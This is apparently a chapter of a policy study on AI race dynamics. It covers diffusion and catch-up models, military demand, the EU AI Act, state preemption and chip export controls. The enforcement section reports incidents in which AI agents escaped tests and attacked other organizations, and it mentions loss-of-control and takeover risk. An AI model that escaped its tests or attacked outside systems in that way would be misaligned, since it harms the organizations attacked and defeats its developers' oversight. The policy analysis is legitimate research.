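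Reducing liability for audited developers gives them a reason to pay for an audit. Whether it makes them safer depends on how much an auditor can detect. If an audit finds dangers that the developer would have missed, the reduced liability may be justified. If it mainly checks documents, the developer becomes less likely to have to pay for harm, even though it has done little to prevent it. Auditors, like insurers, have to judge safety work whose effect on rare catastrophes nobody has measured.

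Some of the framework will also take years to come into effect. Under AB 1405, auditors must register from January 2029, though an order that Newsom signed on September 18 brought some deadlines in the two laws forward by about a year. Mondaq reports that the order also raises the possibility of placing state-approved auditors inside frontier AI companies. Those auditors could see a developer's safety work while the developer was still building a model, when a court or an insurer would normally know very little about that work.

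## Why one state's restraint may not slow a rival state

A law can make developers in one country more careful, but it usually does not bind their rivals abroad, who may then take the lead.

American politicians often make this argument against strict AI rules. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, quote Senator Ted Cruz, who said in May 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style regulation. Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

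1. A state's rule slows its own developers.
2. The rival state's developers do not slow down.
3. The rival closes the gap before the safety gained pays off.
4. Falling behind is worse for the state than the danger it avoids.
5. So the state will not adopt the rule, or will not keep it.

The argument needs all four premises, and none of them is true of every rule or every rival.

### Rules that leave research speed alone

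Many rules do not slow a developer's research. Italy's order against ChatGPT, for example, interrupted a product but not its developer's research.

A state can also require more safety work without giving up its lead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a foreign rival to his model of the race. The rival is six months behind the leading country and does safety research half as productively. If both go at full speed, the probability of a catastrophe caused by either is 80 percent. If the leading state makes its developers raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of their computing power, and they take the increase from serving customers, the probability falls to 57 percent and the lead is as large as without the rule.

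This rule leaves customers worse off and reduces what developers earn from them. Gan's model leaves out the possibility that lower earnings would lead investors to build fewer data centers, in which case the rule would slow research after all.

### How much a follower copies

A rival that wants to go at full speed may still slow down when the leader does, because it has fewer new methods to pick up from the leader through publication, copying, hiring or theft. This spread of methods from a leader to followers is called *diffusion*.

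The law professors Arbel and Tokson give several examples. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but its rivals now knew that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months later. Companies can also train a model on another model's answers, which is called *distillation*. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

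These examples show that methods spread, but not how much of China's progress depends on them. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. Some leads do last. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. The leaders in both have stayed ahead for decades because the technology depends on factories and skills that are hard to copy.

In Gan's model, the follower makes some progress through its own research and also closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month by copying. In a simplified version, the leader is 60 steps ahead, and the follower at first takes 10 steps a month, 2 from its own research and 8 from copying. If the leader stops, the gap shrinks and the follower has less to copy each month. After six months it is still about 19 steps behind and has slowed to about 4.5 steps a month. It catches up after about 12 months, instead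 of the six it would need at its original speed.

The formula for the catch-up time is:

catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

Here *δ* (delta) is the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month (8/60 in the example), and *u* is the ratio of copying to own research when the leader stops (4).

In the full model, research also speeds up over time. The follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from diffusion and again needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. The leading state can therefore pause alone for about a year and stay ahead.

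Gan calculated the 81 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured the actual share. The scenario supplies the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time, and Gan works out how much copying would make both true. In the simplified version, diffusion would supply 94 percent of the follower's progress if the lag were four months and 58 percent if it were eight.

The year may also be too long an estimate. In Gan's baseline, the follower does only as much of its own research as 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would support, and China probably has much more computing power than that. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months without copying anything. Arbel and Tokson think that o1 shifted the competition toward better algorithms, where Chinese developers can innovate instead of following. If they are right, a pause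 by the United States would slow China less than Gan's baseline suggests.

A leader can also slow down without stopping. In the simplified example, the follower never overtakes a leader that takes at least 2 steps a month, the speed of the follower's own research. But if the leader slowed from 10 steps a month to 4, its lead would shrink from 60 steps toward 15. If it then had to stop, the follower would catch up in only about five months.

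### Whether the safety arrives in time

In Gan's baseline, the safety gained from a pause takes effect before the follower catches up. If the leader stops capability research for 12 months and uses the computing power for safety research, the probability of catastrophe falls from 80 to 29 percent. If it uses the computing power to serve customers instead, the probability falls only to 71 percent and the leader loses its lead. A law that only forbade training would not determine which of these uses the leader chose.

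Better security gives the leader more time. If the leader halved the rate of diffusion, for instance by preventing theft, it could pause for about 15 months and lower the probability to 18 percent. The leader can improve security unilaterally, and doing so makes other unilateral measures easier to take.

In this model, a common rule inside one country loses most of its benefit if another country keeps racing. The near-halt that developers would choose under such a rule would let the follower overtake them after about 14 months. To finish first, the leader must use at least 0.85 percent of its computing power for capability research, and the safest constant share is 2.5 percent if safety spending stays as it is. The probability of catastrophe is then 57 percent, compared with about 6 percent without a foreign rival.

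### When a domestic limit adds to the danger

Some rules make the leader's own systems safer but increase the total danger. Gan tests two of them. A *risk ceiling* slows development just enough to keep the monthly hazard below a limit. An *R&D-model lag* makes developers do research with a model from some months earlier, so that the newest model does not speed up the building of its successor. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model for such research is a short lag of this kind.

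Without a rival, the ceiling would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and the lag would lower it to 68 percent. The table shows the effects when the follower races.

| Leader's policy | Catastrophe from either country | From the leader's systems | From the follower's systems | From either country, if the danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
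| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| 5% of computing power for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| Risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| R&D-model lag | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |

The ceiling and the lag fail because they slow development at the most dangerous time. At full speed, the leader covers the second half of the capability scale in about three months, and three quarters of the danger falls in those months. Both rules lengthen this stage, which gives the follower time to build almost equally capable systems with less safety knowledge, so there are two sources of serious danger for longer. A pause at the start slows development while systems are weaker, and a fixed limit on research spreads the delay over the whole of development.

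This result depends on an assumption Gan makes for most of the table, that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, perhaps by using its AI to defend against the other's. Under that assumption, finishing late is very dangerous. The last column drops it. There, the risk ceiling is no worse than racing and the lag is slightly better, but even the 12-month pause leaves a 94 percent probability of catastrophe. Someone who doubts that a winner could stop its rival's AI should therefore worry less about finishing second and more about how careful the rival is.

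A state can influence how careful its rival is by sharing safety research. If the danger lasts until both states finish and the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the probability with the 12-month pause is 47 percent instead of 94 percent.

### What rivals know about each other

Gan's follower keeps to a fixed plan, but real governments respond to what they know or fear about a rival. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let both states choose. They extend a model by Armstrong and colleagues in which the team with the highest score always wins. In their version, a higher score only makes winning more likely, and how much more depends on how *decisive* the race is.

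Suppose two states are equally capable, and each thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. If both choose full safety, each has a 50 percent chance of winning safely. If only one cuts its safety level to 0.7, it faces a 30 percent chance of disaster if it wins. By the paper's formula, with a decisiveness of 1, the cut raises that state's chance of winning only to 57 percent and lowers its chance of winning safely to 40 percent, so it keeps full safety. With a decisiveness of 10, the cut raises its chance of winning to 95 percent and its chance of winning safely to 67 percent, so it cuts safety.

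Knowing a rival's capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. Two states compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut safety to win if they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is safer when both states' capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless the race is very decisive. This helps explain why Armstrong and colleagues, who model a race that is as decisive as possible, found that information was dangerous. Openness between states is more likely to help if AI methods spread quickly and a small lead is worth little.

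In an earlier race, the United States built the atomic bomb partly because it did not know how far Germany had got with its own bomb. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail.

A larger lead does not always make a race safer either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), studies when the state that is behind, the *laggard*, will use a technology before learning how to make it safe. The draft finds that this depends on how much the laggard minds losing and whether it still has a chance of winning.

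In an invented example, the laggard values winning at 100, losing to a milder rival at 70, losing to a bitter enemy at 10, and a disaster at 0. Cutting corners raises its chance of winning by 25 percentage points but brings a 40 percent chance of disaster.

| Situation | Expected value if careful | Expected value if it cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Behind a bitter enemy, 5% chance of winning if careful | 14.5 | 22.2 |
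| Level with a bitter enemy, 50% chance | 55 | 46.5 |
| Behind a milder rival, 5% chance | 71.5 | 47.4 |

A state trailing a bitter enemy gambles on cutting corners because it has little to lose. It would become more careful if it caught up, so a leader that slowed down and let its rival draw level might reduce the danger. But Stafford and colleagues find the opposite when the rivals are only moderately hostile, or when the laggard is too far behind for cutting corners to help. The laggard then avoids that gamble unless it catches up, so a leader that slows down may draw it into a dangerous competition.

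Sharing safety research can increase the total danger, because a state that has avoided a technology as too risky may start using it once it becomes a little safer. Large improvements in safety still help. Even small ones are more likely to help between bitter enemies, who would probably take the risk anyway.

### Whether falling behind is worse than the danger

People who want the United States to stay ahead argue that a hostile state with far better AI could dominate everyone else. Vice President JD Vance has warned that if Americans paused for safety, they could end up "enslaved" to AI controlled by China. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who made a more detailed argument in 2024, feared that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could make a dictatorship permanent. He wanted the United States to build a large lead, then use some of it to slow down and work on safety at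 the critical moment, and to negotiate international rules from a position of strength.

The case for securing a lead is partly an argument for restraint, because a country that is barely ahead cannot safely pause. Gan's model supports that point, but the plan works only if the leader eventually slows down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its developers intended. The paper also warns that China might attack before the United States secured its lead, and that an American monopoly could help a dictator inside the United States.

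Arbel and Tokson make a different objection, that there is no race to win. The race to land a person on the Moon ended once one country did it, but countries can keep improving military AI indefinitely. If methods spread within months, the leader gains only a temporary advantage. To make that advantage permanent, the leader would have to conquer its rival or threaten to destroy it, and Arbel and Tokson doubt that even very advanced AI could disable China's nuclear weapons.

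They accept that AI able to improve itself might produce a lasting lead, but doubt that it will, because returns to research usually diminish and chips, factories and electricity would still limit progress. Amodei's claim in September that AI had begun to speed up its own development makes a lasting lead more plausible, though the leader would still have to improve faster than its rivals could copy its advances.

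An example from Gan shows how much a country's choice between racing and waiting depends on the value of controlling the technology. The country values its survival at 1 and control at another 4. It expects half of that control if both countries race. Racing lowers its payoff by 0.8, and waiting lowers it by 0.2. The danger is 40 percent if both race and 20 percent if only the rival does.

- If the country races, it expects 60 percent of 3, minus 0.8, which is 1.0.
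- If it waits while its rival races, it expects 80 percent of 1, minus 0.2, which is 0.6.

The country therefore races, even though racing doubles the danger. It would wait if control were worth less than about 2.7, or if the danger from two racers were above about 53 percent. Gan says that the values he assigns to survival and control are not based on evidence. People who accept the same facts about AI can therefore disagree about restraint if they value control differently or expect a different level of danger.

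### Whether China is racing

If China is not trying to reach superintelligence first, the United States has less to lose by slowing down. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) treats the race as real and expects it to intensify as AGI gets closer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds it far from clear that the two countries are racing at all. China does not talk or act in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence before the United States, and neither country has adopted the secrecy and controls of the nuclear arms race. The paper cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry. Companies that repeat this story often gain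 from lighter regulation.

The United States has not consistently acted like a country in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a government could hide a program to build superintelligence. China also competes in other ways. Stafford and colleagues describe heavy state investment in Chinese chip production, and Chinese developers release capable models soon after American ones. A country that only wants a strong AI industry may still end up close behind the leader, and Gan's calculations about catching up would then apply to it.

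Believing there is a race can also create one. If the United States speeds up because it expects China to race, Chinese officials may see a threat and speed up too. Arbel and Tokson call this a *security dilemma*, in which each country's attempt to protect itself makes the other feel less safe. The dilemma resembles the stag hunt.

### What military demand changes

Armed forces want AI for intelligence, cyberattacks, planning and weapons. This creates a second prize, which competition law and data rules cannot easily reduce.

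Suppose the leader among three developers won a military prize as large as the commercial one, in addition to the commercial prize. By Gan's formula for domestic races, the hurdle would rise from 8.3 to about 10.8 percent a month. If competition law then halved the commercial prize, the hurdle would fall only to about 9.8 percent. Without the military prize, the same halving would lower it from 8.3 to about 5.8 percent.

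Direct payments have so far been much smaller than this. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The maximum for each contract is less than a seventh of what Anthropic agreed to pay authors that year for downloading their books. Military demand probably affects the race more by shaping what governments believe they need than through these payments.

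Military competition also makes the race harder to observe. A company has to show customers its products, but an army may gain most from an ability that its enemies do not know about. When progress is harder to observe, states, like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, have more to gain by secretly breaking an agreement to slow down. Secrecy also keeps out many people who might notice a danger, including independent researchers and most auditors.

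Finally, a government that wants the best military AI is competing in the race it is supposed to regulate. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a 2026 order that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which means accepting AI that may not do what people intend. A regulator in the same government would have to overrule him to require a slower pace.

Speed matters on the battlefield too. Arbel and Tokson report that both sides in the Russia-Ukraine war use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. If one army lets machines decide faster than people can, its enemy has a reason to do the same.

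### Military exceptions in civilian law

The EU's AI Act does not cover AI systems that are exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes, whether a public body or a private company uses them. One reason is that the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. The act does apply if a company also supplies the system for civilian purposes, so it covers a chatbot that anyone can buy, even if soldiers use it too.

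The GDPR also does not cover national security activities, so an intelligence agency may be able to use personal data that a commercial developer could not, depending on its country's law.

American law protects military suppliers from some liability for design defects. The Supreme Court set the rule in 1988, in a case about a Marine who drowned when he could not open his helicopter's escape hatch. A manufacturer is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. If courts applied this rule to AI, a developer could sell a dangerous system to the military with less fear of being sued than if it sold the system to the public.

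Competition law also has an exception. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can allow companies to make voluntary agreements that help national defense, and companies that follow these agreements have a defense against antitrust suits. Congress mainly wanted to help companies produce more.

Armed forces must still obey the laws of war, and Defense Department policy requires human judgment over the use of force. These rules concern how soldiers use weapons and do not limit how fast a developer may build a more capable model.

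The exceptions matter less while armies mostly use versions of commercial models, because civilian law covers much of the work of developing those models. They would matter more if a state built its own frontier model or took over a developer. A strict civilian law could then slow civilian development while the state's secret work continued.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

A 2026 dispute shows how a government can use its power as a customer against a developer that sets limits. Anthropic did not let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes and argued that a supplier should not decide what the military may do. Anthropic replied that current AI was not reliable enough to control such weapons.

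Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the United States normally uses for suppliers it suspects of serving a foreign enemy. The designation threatened both Anthropic's own contract and its business with defense contractors. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department the same day, though it said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

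Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation. In April an appeals court in Washington left a designation under a separate law in force while it considered the case.

The government penalized Anthropic for limiting what customers could do with its models. Anthropic had not offered to build them more slowly, so the dispute is indirect evidence about the pace of development. It gives other developers a reason to expect trouble if they refuse something the military wants, and a developer that delayed a model the military was waiting for might expect the same. The threat did not stop Anthropic from delaying the pretraining of its next model that November.

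## How far one state's law reaches, and why it is relaxed

A state cannot order a foreign developer to slow down, but it can set conditions for selling to its people. If its market is large enough, developers on other continents may accept those conditions.

Suppose a city requires better brakes on every bus that picks up passengers there. A company from the next town has to fit them to any bus it uses for that, and it may fit them to its whole fleet because one kind of bus is cheaper to maintain. But the city cannot decide how fast the company's buses go elsewhere.

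### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this kind of influence the *Brussels effect*, after the city where the EU makes many of its laws. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) summarizes her argument that companies often adopt European rules even where those rules have no legal force, because the EU's market is large and its rules are strict. For example, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold point out that Apple switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them.

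Bradford's theory has five conditions. The market must be large, and its regulators must be able to enforce their rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere and apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as European consumers. Following the rules everywhere must also be cheaper than making a separate version for Europe.

Suppose a developer earns 100 a year, 20 of it in the EU. Following the EU's rules costs 6 if the developer does so worldwide. Following them only in Europe costs 3, plus 5 to maintain two versions. The developer will follow the rules worldwide, because 6 is less than 8. If maintaining two versions cost only 1, it would make a separate European version. If the cheapest way of complying cost more than 20, it would leave the EU.

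The effect can also spread through politics and contracts. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) predicts that Guatemalan companies that follow the EU's AI rules will lobby for the same rules at home, so that their competitors bear the same costs. In a race, this could bring one state's rule closer to a common rule. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) adds that a European client can write the EU's requirements into its contract with a foreign supplier, even if the law does not cover that supplier.

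AI only partly meets the last of Bradford's conditions. Training a frontier model costs so much that a developer is unlikely to train a separate one for Europe, so a rule about how the model is trained or tested could affect customers everywhere. But the developer can easily vary the product built on the model, for instance by labeling AI-generated pictures only in Europe or launching there later.

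### What the AI Act covers

The EU's main AI law, the AI Act, took effect in stages from August 2024. Under *Article 2*, it applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. An American or Chinese developer that sells its model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control.

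None of these duties limits how fast developers can advance AI. A voluntary code of practice comes closer, because developers that sign its safety chapter promise to continue developing a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Each developer largely chooses its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, the signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but not Meta.

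The act generally does not cover a model that nobody sells or uses in the EU, or research and testing before a product reaches the market. These gaps matter because developers often use their best models internally first, including to build the next ones. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and cites an estimate that developers' internal models are about two months ahead of public ones on average.

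Pistillo considers it an open question whether the act covers this internal use. One argument for coverage is that developers usually build the model into a larger system, such as a coding agent that can use other software. A passage in the act's introduction suggests that the model counts as being on the market if a developer puts such a system into service in the EU. But the same passage exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

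Even on a broad reading, the act applies only if there is some connection to Europe, such as staff there who use the internal system or its results. A developer could avoid that connection by keeping the system and its results away from its European offices. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes another possible way to avoid the act, in which a person makes the final decision and the developer then argues that what reached Europe was not an AI system's output.

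The Brussels effect is therefore strongest for rules about products, which bind foreign developers wherever they are based but leave most research unrestricted. A limit on research could slow a race much more, but it would mainly bind developers working in the state that adopted it.

### The first months of enforcement

The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models before their release, restrict market access and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

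A developer with €50 billion in turnover would risk a fine of at most €1.5 billion. It might accept that risk if it thought arriving first was worth much more. If it earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe, losing access to that market would be a stronger threat, since it would lose €10 billion a year.

The Commission first used its powers in late August, when it sent formal requests for information. It asked developers of advanced models about safety and security, and more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

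It has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their AI agents broke out of tests and attacked other organizations. Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In November the Commission asked for more details, including how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

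Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The report relied on unnamed sources, and a spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

These proceedings could test the exemption for research, since the agents escaped during internal work. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment. If that view prevailed, a developer that sells in Europe would have to take more care with research done in California. Otherwise, the act would have little influence on the stage of development that matters most in a race.

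There is little evidence so far that the act has changed developers' behavior. The companies have answered questions and most of the leading ones have signed the code, but many already had safety policies of their own. In addition, the duties had applied for almost a year when the agents escaped.

### Products withheld from Europe

A developer can respond to a strict rule by keeping its product out of the market. Lancieri and colleagues report that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next model for text and images in the EU because European regulation was unpredictable. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act for holding back its AI features, which reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after American ones.

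These delays show that companies can treat Europe separately, which weakens the Brussels effect. The AI Act may not have caused them, because Apple complained about competition rules, and Meta was in a dispute over its use of personal data at the time. A company that wants looser rules also has a reason to blame regulation for a late launch.

Withholding a product does little to slow research. Suppose a market provided a fifth of both the prize and every developer's ordinary business. By Gan's formula, even excluding all developers from that market would leave the hurdle unchanged at 8.3 percent a month, because it would reduce what each could win and what each could lose in a catastrophe by the same proportion.

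### Work that moves abroad

*Leakage* occurs when a law restrains an activity in one country and the activity then moves to, or grows in, another. If a law stopped ten research projects and four of them reappeared abroad, leakage would be 40 percent. Nobody has produced a reliable estimate of leakage for AI development.

Most talk of relocation has involved threats or predictions. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. Lancieri and colleagues suggest that the Trump administration's light regulation may encourage companies to move work to the United States, but they do not name a developer that has done so for this reason.

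This is weak evidence that leakage would be small under a stricter law. A developer that moves its research out of Europe is still subject to the AI Act if it sells there, so it has little reason to move. A limit on research itself would give it a much stronger reason, but no government has tried one that would seriously slow a frontier developer.

The evidence of leakage is better for American chip controls. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train AI models on Nvidia chips in data centers there. The controls had made such chips hard to buy in China, so the work moved to a country where engineers could rent them.

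A frontier developer would find it harder to move everything, because it needs electricity, data centers and hundreds of specialists. If the United States wanted to limit research at home, it could also use export licenses to stop developers from taking their models abroad. The Commerce Department began to require similar licenses for certain Anthropic models in June 2026. However, researchers could still leave and take their knowledge with them.

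### Why Europe delayed part of the AI Act

A government may also relax its rules because it fears companies or investment will go elsewhere. People often cite the EU's delay of its rules for *high-risk* AI systems as an example. These rules, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026, cover uses that can seriously affect people, such as choosing job applicants or identifying people by their faces.

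In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems start 6 or 12 months, depending on the type of system, after it confirmed that technical standards and other compliance tools were ready. Under the proposal, the rules would start no later than December 2, 2027, for most of these systems and August 2, 2028, for those built into regulated products (Niestadt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The final law fixes these as the start dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

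The legislators' stated reason, in the second recital of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), was that late standards and slow preparations by national governments had made compliance harder than expected. A company cannot easily prove that its system meets an unfinished standard.

Foreign competition was part of the wider argument for the proposal. Niestadt traces the proposal to the Commission's plan to make the EU more competitive, and quotes a report's claim that too much regulation can hold back European companies "compared to other blocs". Mondaq's *The EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* quotes the EU's economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, as saying that Europe could not accept the consequences of "failing to keep up". China Daily (2025) reported that the Commission also wanted to head off criticism from large technology companies, though an official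 insisted that "simplification is not deregulation".

Late standards explain why the EU needed some delay, but not fully why it chose fixed dates. Companies will now have until December 2027 even if the standards are ready much sooner. CCIA Europe, a technology lobby group, had asked for exactly these dates. But fixed dates also make planning easier, so the request does not prove that lobbying decided the matter.

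The delay is unlikely to help Europe much against foreign rivals. The Commission estimated that it would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, which is very little across the whole EU. The law that introduced the delay did not postpone the duties that bind frontier developers, and it added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent.

Europe therefore relaxed its rules on how businesses use AI but began to enforce its rules on the most capable models. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has even cited competition as a reason for oversight. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she warned in October that companies under pressure might release products they had not tested enough.

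Europe may also relax its rules under threat from another government. Soares reports that when the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google in July 2026, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Such threats could make the Commission more cautious about punishing OpenAI or Anthropic, although Bloomberg's report suggests that the Commission was still preparing to act.

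### Washington against the states

In the United States, federal officials have tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives added a ten-year ban on state AI laws to a tax and spending bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and to withhold some federal money from states that kept them.

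Foreign competition was central to Trump's reasons. He wrote in the order that the United States was in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI, and that to win, its companies had to be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation. He also objected to the cost of following 50 different sets of rules, an objection that would make sense even if China had no AI industry, and he accused some states of forcing companies to build ideological bias into their models.

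An executive order cannot cancel a state law, and states have responded to Trump's order in different ways. New York's governor signed a law on frontier AI eight days after Trump signed the order. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a narrower one. But businesses had opposed the original law since before the order, and it dealt with decisions about matters such as jobs and housing, so its replacement is weak evidence of whether states will give up rules for frontier developers.

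State laws matter more to the race than the states' size suggests, because they can apply where developers do their research. Pistillo points out that California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California. The law does not limit how fast developers may work, and its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, but it covers internal use, which the EU's AI Act may miss.

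If federal officials removed laws like this without replacing them, regulators would know less about the AI systems that developers use to build newer ones. But if Congress replaced them with an equally strict national law, companies would have only one set of rules to follow and could not escape it by moving from California to Texas. The objection to 50 different laws is therefore as much an argument for one national law as for no law.

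### Slowing the rival with chip controls

A state that fears losing its lead can try to slow its rival as well as its own developers. *Export controls* require companies to get a license before selling certain goods abroad. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and equipment for making advanced chips. These chips are easier to control than ideas because few companies can produce them.

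In Gan's model, controls like these would reduce the follower's own research. If that research were halved in the simplified example from the previous section, the follower would need about 16 months instead of 12 to catch a leader that had stopped. The leading state could then pause for about four months longer, though a leader that kept racing at full speed would increase its lead.

The controls would help less if China could rent chips abroad. They also do not directly stop Chinese developers from copying American methods, and in Gan's baseline the follower makes most of its progress by copying.

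Experience with the controls supports both sides. Nvidia designed the H800 chip to stay within the original limits, and DeepSeek trained a competitive model on about 2,000 of them. The United States banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The controls seem to have made progress harder for DeepSeek without stopping it.

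American policy has also changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the government restricted the H20, another chip Nvidia had designed for China. Three months later it said it would allow sales again. In January 2026 the Commerce Department formally adopted a more flexible policy on licenses. A leading state cannot safely rely on its controls for a long pause if it may soon loosen them.

### Retaliation and self-sufficiency

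The United States tightened its chip controls again on December 2, 2024. The next day, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these materials in electronics and military equipment. Controls that give a leader more time can also make a rival government more hostile, and so less willing to agree to a common rule.

US export controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. In May 2024 it set up a state investment fund for the chip industry with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. China had wanted its own chip industry long before the controls began in 2022. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips that the United States still allowed them to buy, which suggests that the officials were willing to accept a short-term loss to make China more independent.

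If China succeeds in making its own chips, the controls will gradually stop slowing it down, and a US promise to sell it chips will be worth little in negotiations. The controls may therefore provide extra time only once. They also keep China behind, and in the draft by Stafford and colleagues, a state that trails a bitter enemy may take more risks to catch up.

### Limits on sending data abroad

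States also restrict the transfer of data to their rivals. Since April 2025 an American rule has banned or restricted deals that would give China and five other countries access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans, such as genetic data on more than 100 people or health or financial data on more than 10,000. China requires a security review before companies can export certain important data, or personal data about very large numbers of people. The EU allows companies to send personal data to countries with weaker protection only if they add safeguards. In 2025 Ireland's data-protection authority fined TikTok €530 million over transfers to China.

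These limits probably slow frontier development less than chip controls do. Chinese and American developers can still train on public web pages in both English and Chinese. The limits matter more for AI products that depend on private records, such as medical systems, because a country can reserve its patients' data for its own companies.

Data limits can also divide the market. Lancieri and colleagues expect governments to protect their independence in training data and computing power, while cooperating where they have most to gain. A developer shut out of foreign markets has less to gain from winning the race, but one protected from foreign competitors at home may have more to gain, so the net effect on racing is unclear.

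### Competition law against foreign companies

A state can also use competition law against a rival's companies. In December 2024, a week after the United States introduced new chip controls, China began investigating Nvidia for suspected breaches of the conditions attached to its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. One condition was that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms, but American law now barred it from selling them its best chips. In September 2025 China's competition authority announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law, without explaining how.

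The timing suggests retaliation, but an investigation of Nvidia is not unusual. Zheng (2025), in *Antitrust in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, notes that the EU, the United States and China have all investigated large companies such as Nvidia over possible abuse of dominance in AI infrastructure, and that all three have been cautious. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, so even an authority with no interest in the AI race would have reason to investigate it.

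China's investigation of Google was more clearly tied to the trade dispute. China announced it in February 2025, just as new American tariffs took effect, and reportedly dropped it that September during trade talks. A company that expects diplomacy to decide such a case has little reason to change its behavior, so the case is unlikely to reduce its incentive to race.

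## Agreements between states

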